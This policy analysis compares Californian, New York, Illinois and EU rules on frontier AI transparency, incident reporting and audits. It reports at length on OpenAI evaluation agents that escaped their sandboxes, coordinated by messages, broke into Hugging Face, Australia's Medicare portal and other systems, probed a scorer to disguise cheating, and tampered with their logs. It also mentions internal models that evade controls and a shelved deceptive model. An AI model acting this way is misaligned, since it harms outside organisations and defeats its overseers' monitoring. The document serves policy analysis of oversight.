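Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services has no automatic right to the assessment behind a released model's published summary. It can therefore know less about the model than the EU's AI Office does, even though Californians can read more about it than Europeans can.

In all three states, a developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But it does not have to send that version to the regulator, so officials may never check whether a redaction was necessary. In Illinois, however, the auditor will see the unredacted documents.

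All three states exempt from their public-records laws the internal-use reports that regulators receive, so outsiders such as journalists cannot get them through records requests. New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators intended, but someone may challenge it.

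California's regulator must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027, but that duty does not cover the internal-use summaries. New York and Illinois let their regulators also publish anything they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include general findings from the summaries. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives.

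### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The three state laws define a catastrophe by its casualties or the cost of the damage, but they do not set an acceptable probability. One developer could comply with its own framework and still release a model with an estimated 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, while another developer's framework could rule out any chance above 1 in 100,000.

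EU signatories also set their own criteria for accepting risk, but they must justify the criteria to the AI Office, define their risk tiers by measurable capabilities and allow a margin for error. The Act separately requires them to mitigate systemic risks, so a developer cannot defend itself just by showing that it followed a weak framework.

In the states, compliance depends much more on the developer's wording. The following example involves two invented companies whose models perform identically in tests:

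| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in the framework | No release if novices using the model complete at least 20% more of a sensitive laboratory task than novices using a search engine, unless testers fail to bypass its safeguards in 500 hours | "Appropriate" safeguards if the model gives novices "meaningful" help |
| Test results | Novices complete 30% more, and testers bypass the safeguards in 40 hours | The same |
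| If the company releases the model | It has clearly broken its framework | It can argue that it considered the safeguards appropriate |

If the attorney general had a 90% chance of winning a case against Company A and a 10% chance against Company B, their expected penalties for one violation would be at most $900,000 and $100,000, so the company that made the clearer promise would face the larger legal risk. Even the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company in the top tier, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

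Company A could also change its framework before release. California would give it 30 days to publish the change, so people might use the model for weeks before then. The old framework would still be on its website, however, and a large developer must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 gives developers little reason to prefer a testable promise to a vague one, but they have other reasons to be precise. Customers and investors may trust a company more if they can check its promises, and the company's engineers need to know when to stop a release.

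### Models that never leave the company

A model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. For example, if a large frontier developer gives a new model only to its own engineers to help with research, the model could evade the developer's controls while writing the company's software.

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. The model counts as a frontier model only once its training has passed the threshold, so the duties that apply partway through are less clear. Once the model passes the threshold, the company's framework must cover it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must also include any assessment of internal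 risk in its next summary to the state.

But the public may never learn that the model exists, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

New York's act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California, but it would probably apply if engineers in a New York office used the model.

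It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside a company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that uses a model to design the next one could claim that this is research. A recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties.

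The Code reduces this uncertainty a little, because a signatory's framework must take account of the models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells. But the model report is due only when a model goes on the market. The AI Office may have more access if the company has released another model from the same pre-training run, since the Commission would generally count both as one model.

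Even California's law, the clearest of the four, leaves several gaps:

- **Timing:** The company does not have to tell anyone before it starts using the model. On a quarterly schedule, it could use the model for almost three months before the state receives a summary.
- **Content:** The duty covers a summary of "any assessment". If the company has not carried out an assessment, it has nothing to summarise, although it may have broken its framework. SB 53 also gives the state no express right to request the full assessment.
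- **Scale:** Legislators did not define "extensively". A company could begin with a small team and add users gradually without a clear point at which it must review the risks.
- **Smaller firms:** A frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs neither a framework nor internal-use summaries.
- **Government work:** SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

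The first gap matters most for models that help with AI research, because three months may be long enough to train a successor. A short notice before internal use would give regulators time to ask questions without making the company wait for permission.

### Protection for employees who speak up

When a company uses a model only internally, its employees may be the only people who can contradict what it says about the model. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the employee monthly updates.

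If the employee shows that their report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a high standard, but few employees can benefit from it because the law covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who notices a problem by chance must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

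Illinois copied the definition and the internal channel but not the rule on proof. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches and protects workers in any role.

### Why leave the assessment to the company?

The approach behind these laws is called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted as its guiding principle. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, expanded his later bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

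The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, gives the fullest defence. It argues that a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for evidence may act too late. Companies have much of the expertise needed to assess risks, so the law lets them design their own practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Governments can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have ties to the companies concerned. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

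John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A company can replace an outdated test within days, whereas legislators may need a year to amend a law that prescribes it. But a company can relax a strict test just as quickly. Legislators could avoid both problems by setting the required level of safety in law and letting companies choose how to demonstrate it.

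Security and trade secrets are good reasons to limit what companies publish. Detailed results from a test of biological weapons knowledge could help an attacker, and a description of training methods could help a competitor. But these concerns are weaker reasons to withhold the results from a regulator. California already requires its Office of Emergency Services to restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and could protect full assessments in the same way. Each extra copy would still give thieves another target, so regulators might instead read the most sensitive parts on the company's premises.

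Employees may write less frankly about a model's dangers if they expect a prosecutor to read their words, and a company that must hand over every assessment may write fewer of them. Letting companies submit summaries instead also carries a risk, because the author can leave out the most worrying findings. Regulators could reduce the temptation to hide bad findings by specifying which assessments a company must carry out, so that a missing document would be as noticeable as a bad result.

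Critics also doubt that SB 53 requires much verification. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. A regulator that receives only summaries can check whether a company's account is consistent, but cannot easily tell whether it is true. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

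Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, now wants to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) announces recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and independent assessors would test models during training, development and deployment. Newsom accuses the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to companies, a criticism that also applies to parts of SB 53.

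The recommendations would need new legislation, but they answer the main objection to vague frameworks, because companies could no longer choose the standard the state judges them by. Testing during development would also cover models before their developers relied on them internally. The state would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision SB 53 leaves to developers. Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them run many of the tests, but it gives them no special authority to make that decision for everyone else.

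## What outsiders learned about incidents and unreleased models

Frontier developers keep most of their risk assessments private, so outsiders usually learn that a model is dangerous from an incident report, a victim, a journalist or the company's own announcement. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the computers of several outside organisations. These cases are early evidence of how much outsiders can learn through incident-reporting laws.

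### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). The definition has four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
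- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last category can apply before anyone is harmed, so if a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would often not have to report the theft.

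In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents", defined as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch (2026) explains in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding.

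| | Must harm have occurred? | Who receives the report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes under the Act's definition, but the Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California | Yes, except for deception | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
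| Illinois | As in California | Emergency Management Agency | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. New York's deadline will be 72 hours.

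According to LawAI, an incident report under California's SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the law covers the incident, a statement of whether the company was using the model internally, and a "short and plain" description. The law does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Agents found a flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly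 responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the package server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
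| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails, and later rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to trace the attack to its own models |
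| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and no reporting deadline could have made it report the breach before then. It had earlier clues, but the people who handled the July server failure did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

The public account changed as more evidence came out. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described models so focused on the test that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, published their own 91-page analysis. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. About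 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their analysis is a weaker check on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions it had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how likely the behaviour is to recur.

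Hugging Face was also an important source. Its report ran to 23 pages when OpenAI had published only short statements, according to Fortune (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that the two companies' early accounts differed on how the agents first got in. If the victim had been a small firm without a security team, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

### Whether the law required a report

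Arnold and Llerena conclude that California's law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR and Redwood have since found that agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, which strengthens the case that the deception category applies.

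According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the exclusion for tests covers OpenAI's evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think it probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Their reading seems better, since the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

The hardest condition to satisfy is a materially higher catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that agents able to break into one company could also break into a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could answer that the damage was limited and that every improvement in hacking ability raises the risk a little. LawAI also notes that public data do not show whether the main model used enough training compute to count as a frontier model.

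The deadline makes these questions harder. The fifteen days after OpenAI identified its models as the source ended on 4 August, three weeks before METR and Redwood published their evidence of concealment. A developer has to decide whether an incident qualifies before finishing the investigation that would settle that. New York and Illinois will have the same problem because they use the same definition.

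The position in the EU is also uncertain. Herbosch finds that a literal reading creates no duty to report, because "property" seems to mean physical objects and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. On the Commission's reading, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to trigger the duty, and he argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which takes the same approach as the Commission.

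The AI Act may not apply to a model that its developer has never put on the market. Herbosch argues that the duty to report the breach could still apply, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part in it. A model needs only to contribute indirectly to a serious incident to trigger the duty, and the report would then have to cover every model that played a significant role. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the duty because the Act exempts testing before release. MLex (2026) points out that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how it applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

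OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. The EU regulator therefore received information that California, where OpenAI is based, may not have been guaranteed under its own law. Because the legal duty to report is so uncertain, OpenAI's report may reflect its willingness to report more than the strength of the Act.

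### The Medicare breach and two incidents from May

OpenAI handled other incidents differently:

| Target | Happened in 2026 | Became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a registry of software packages | May | 11 September | No |
| A German-language website | May | 4 September | Accounts differ |
| Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal | June | 23 September | OpenAI has not said |
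| Hugging Face | July | 16 July | Yes |

Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident and concluded that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

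In the other May incident, agents used the German-language website as an improvised message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but Euractiv writes that the company did not report this case. The spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Even with a legal duty to report incidents, journalists could not easily establish whether OpenAI had reported this one.

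The Medicare breach is the clearest example of a government learning late about an incident. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government didn't hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The agent accessed both public and non-public files, Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached!* (2026) reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

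Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The three months between breach and disclosure could include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell Australia, and a reporting deadline shortens only the second. Some of the delay may also have been Australia's, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts revealing "delays and worries in Canberra".

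Based on the public facts, California probably had no right to a report on the Medicare breach, because nobody was injured and there is no clear sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. In the EU, OpenAI's duty to report again depends on whether the Commission's broader definition holds and whether the Act covers the model. Even a clear duty to report would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because all four laws send reports to a regulator in the jurisdiction that passed them. Australia would have had to hear from that regulator or from OpenAI.

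Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office formally requested more information after it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Its questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

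### Whether earlier reports would have prevented harm

None of these cases proves that earlier disclosure would have protected anyone. The agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face in three days, so even a report within the Code's five-day deadline would have come too late.

A duty to report near misses might have done more. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to that discovery, the state would have known about it by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. Officials could then have asked OpenAI how it was isolating its agents. But they would have had to recognize, from a short description, a danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed with full access to the evidence.

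The stronger case for prompt reports is that a victim that knows what an agent did can change passwords, check for copied files and look for other ways in. Australia couldn't do any of this while it was unaware of the breach.

Companies have also disclosed a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face one day after discovering it, let outside researchers read its agents' reasoning, and in September introduced a framework for reporting such incidents faster. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, mostly from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). Many of these cases became public several months after they happened, but without OpenAI's disclosures the public would have known very little.

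Companies are hard to compare using these disclosures. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped their controls. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers may have had no such incidents, missed them or not disclosed them. The number of incidents a company publishes therefore partly reflects how open it is, and treating that number as a safety ranking gives companies a reason to publish less.

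### Unreleased models in the press

Outsiders know even less about the decisions companies make before releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

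The decision is evidence that a company's own standards can stop a release, even at a commercial cost. But SB 53 requires a public transparency report only for models that a developer deploys, so OpenAI did not have to publish the test results. Outsiders cannot judge from the press reports how badly the model failed, or whether another company would have released it. They also cannot tell how often companies release models after similar results.

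On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had struggled to contain or control such models in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

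This testimony doesn't establish how many employees share the concern or how dangerous the models are, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. Still, the companies did not dismiss the problem in their answers. Outsiders had no official document to check the testimony against, because California keeps companies' internal-use summaries confidential.

Outside researchers can get firmer evidence if a company gives them access. With such access, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October 2026.

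### Measuring what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models.

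The fall overstates how much companies' habits changed. The researchers introduced new indicators and included developers such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, so part of the difference comes from a harder test and a different group of companies. The index measures how much a company publishes, not whether the information is true or the model is safe. The researchers finished before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so their results are a baseline for judging that law's effect.

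Compliance with SB 53 is harder to measure, because the law mostly holds each company to its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The complaint shows that outsiders can use a published framework to challenge a company, although vague wording gives the company a defence.

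Companies can also change their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, rates nine leading AI companies on safety. According to KQED, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. A company that meets its current framework may therefore be doing less than it promised a year earlier. A useful compliance study would have to compare each framework with its earlier versions, as well as check the company's conduct against the latest one.

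Some EU duties leave less room for interpretation, but early compliance has been discouraging. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that several major developers were slow to provide the training data information the AI Act requires, and that their disclosures remained vague.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The Hugging Face breach has prompted efforts to change California's SB 53. An executive order directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition of "critical safety incident" that covers loss of control. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the breach, according to Goryachev, a technology commentator.

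LawAI recommends requiring developers to report certain events even if they cause no harm, including theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack a model carries out by itself. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The duty would cover all their foundation models, even those below the compute threshold. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.

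These categories would be much easier to apply than the present ones. A company can tell whether its model attacked someone else's server, but not always whether the attack demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The duty to detect incidents also matters because, without it, a company that stopped looking for them would have less to report.

The main drawback is the number of reports. METR found earlier in 2026 that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, and many of those attempts could count as getting around a developer's controls. A small state office might miss the important reports among hundreds of minor ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving companies more time to report less urgent events and letting them combine or anonymise some reports. California could also require immediate notice only when a model reaches systems outside the company, which would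 have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents.

Companies may still hesitate to report if doing so invites fines and bad publicity. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch discusses going further with a safe harbour like aviation's, which shields people from sanctions when they report problems. This would probably produce more reports, but a careless company could use it to escape punishment for a breach it should have prevented. Regulators could limit the protection to prompt and complete reports, which would give companies a reason to report a breach before outside researchers do.

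More reports to California or Brussels would not by themselves help a victim in another country. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. LawAI's amendments would let California share reports with the federal government and other states, and warn other developers with the same weakness. An Australian agency would still depend on one of these authorities or the developer choosing to pass on the warning.

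## Outside audits: who chooses, pays and reads them

METR and Redwood Research were able to examine the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI chose which week of evidence they studied. It also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Their findings still contradicted OpenAI's first account, so an outside check can work even when the company being examined pays part of the bill.

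From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of every large frontier developer. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI. In all these schemes the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and evidence from other industries suggests this matters a great deal.

### What an auditor can check

| Kind of check | Question | Access needed | Skills needed |
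|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its framework promises? | Unredacted framework, test records, release decisions, staff | Tracing decisions through records |
| Adequacy review | Would the framework keep risk low if the company followed it? | Full risk assessments and the reasons for each threshold | Expertise in biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI control |
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The model, preferably also without safeguards, and computing power | Designing and running tests |

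The two invented companies described earlier had models that performed identically in tests. If both released their models, a compliance auditor would report that Company A had broken its specific promise, but might find nothing wrong at Company B, which had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. An adequacy reviewer would criticise Company B's framework, and an evaluator would find the same danger in both models. Passing a compliance audit therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe, and a company can make passing easier by promising less.

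Model evaluation measures danger most directly, but its results apply only to the version tested. A compliance auditor can review a year of decisions, including those about models never released outside the company. An earlier version of California's SB 813, one of the two new laws, called for both minimum standards based on legal requirements and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded them, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

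### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict, since private auditors needed certification, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

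But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

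The researchers worked with the board on an experiment covering 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
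- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
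| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have made up pollution figures that were low enough to pass but high enough to be believable. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

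The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

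The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report, because the board saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Making audits more honest might have changed little if the board had been unwilling to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor facing rechecks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants did the hiring. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the board approved random assignment,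 fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and brought them into force in January 2015.

### From factories to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it a few days later. An AI audit is nearly as easy to check only when the company has made testable promises. If Company A says that testers attacked its safeguards for 500 hours, a second auditor can check the logs and repeat some of the attacks on a stored copy of the model. A second auditor can't check in the same way whether Company B's safeguards were "appropriate".

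Random assignment is also harder in a small market. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, whereas only a few organisations may be able to audit a frontier developer, and some of them already work for one. A state could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest and draw from the rest, but that might leave only two or three.

The small market makes the underlying problem worse, though, because an audit firm with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. In Gujarat, an audit team could audit up to 15 plants, so losing one mattered less, yet auditors still falsified their reports. I therefore expect rechecks to carry over to AI better than random assignment, since a regulator can recheck a sample of the work however few auditors there are. The New York State Comptroller's staff did something similar when they re-examined bias audits of hiring tools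 and found problems the city had missed.

### Boeing and the limits of delegated checking

An honest checker can still fail if the company withholds information the checker needs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, and it did so for the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft entered service in 2017, and two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

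Majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. Their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots about MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. They also found a conflict of interest among the Boeing employees who did certification tasks for the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

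These employees were less independent than an outside auditor would be, so the case does not directly test the AI laws. But even if a central fund had paid them, the FAA would still not have known how MCAS worked. An auditor needs the right to see the evidence, and the regulator needs enough in-house expertise to notice when something is missing.

### Published audits of online platforms

The EU already requires some companies to publish audits of how they manage risk. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check, among other things, how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. Companies may redact the published report, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete version.

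The first reports came out in late 2024, and several platforms received negative opinions. Auditors that a company chooses and pays can evidently reach negative conclusions, at least when a regulator will read the full report. But the law doesn't define the "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures it requires against systemic risks, and some auditors relied partly on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. This makes it hard to compare platforms' results, and AI auditors will face the same difficulty with frontier frameworks.

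### The Illinois audit

In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. According to the text passed by the General Assembly, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.

These rules prevent the crudest form of corruption, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The audit provisions don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, though even Gujarat's old system had such a limit. They also don't provide for anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

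The audit covers one section of the act. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal risks and avoid misleading statements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. The audit need not cover the duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section, but the auditor can check whether the company followed its own incident-response procedures.

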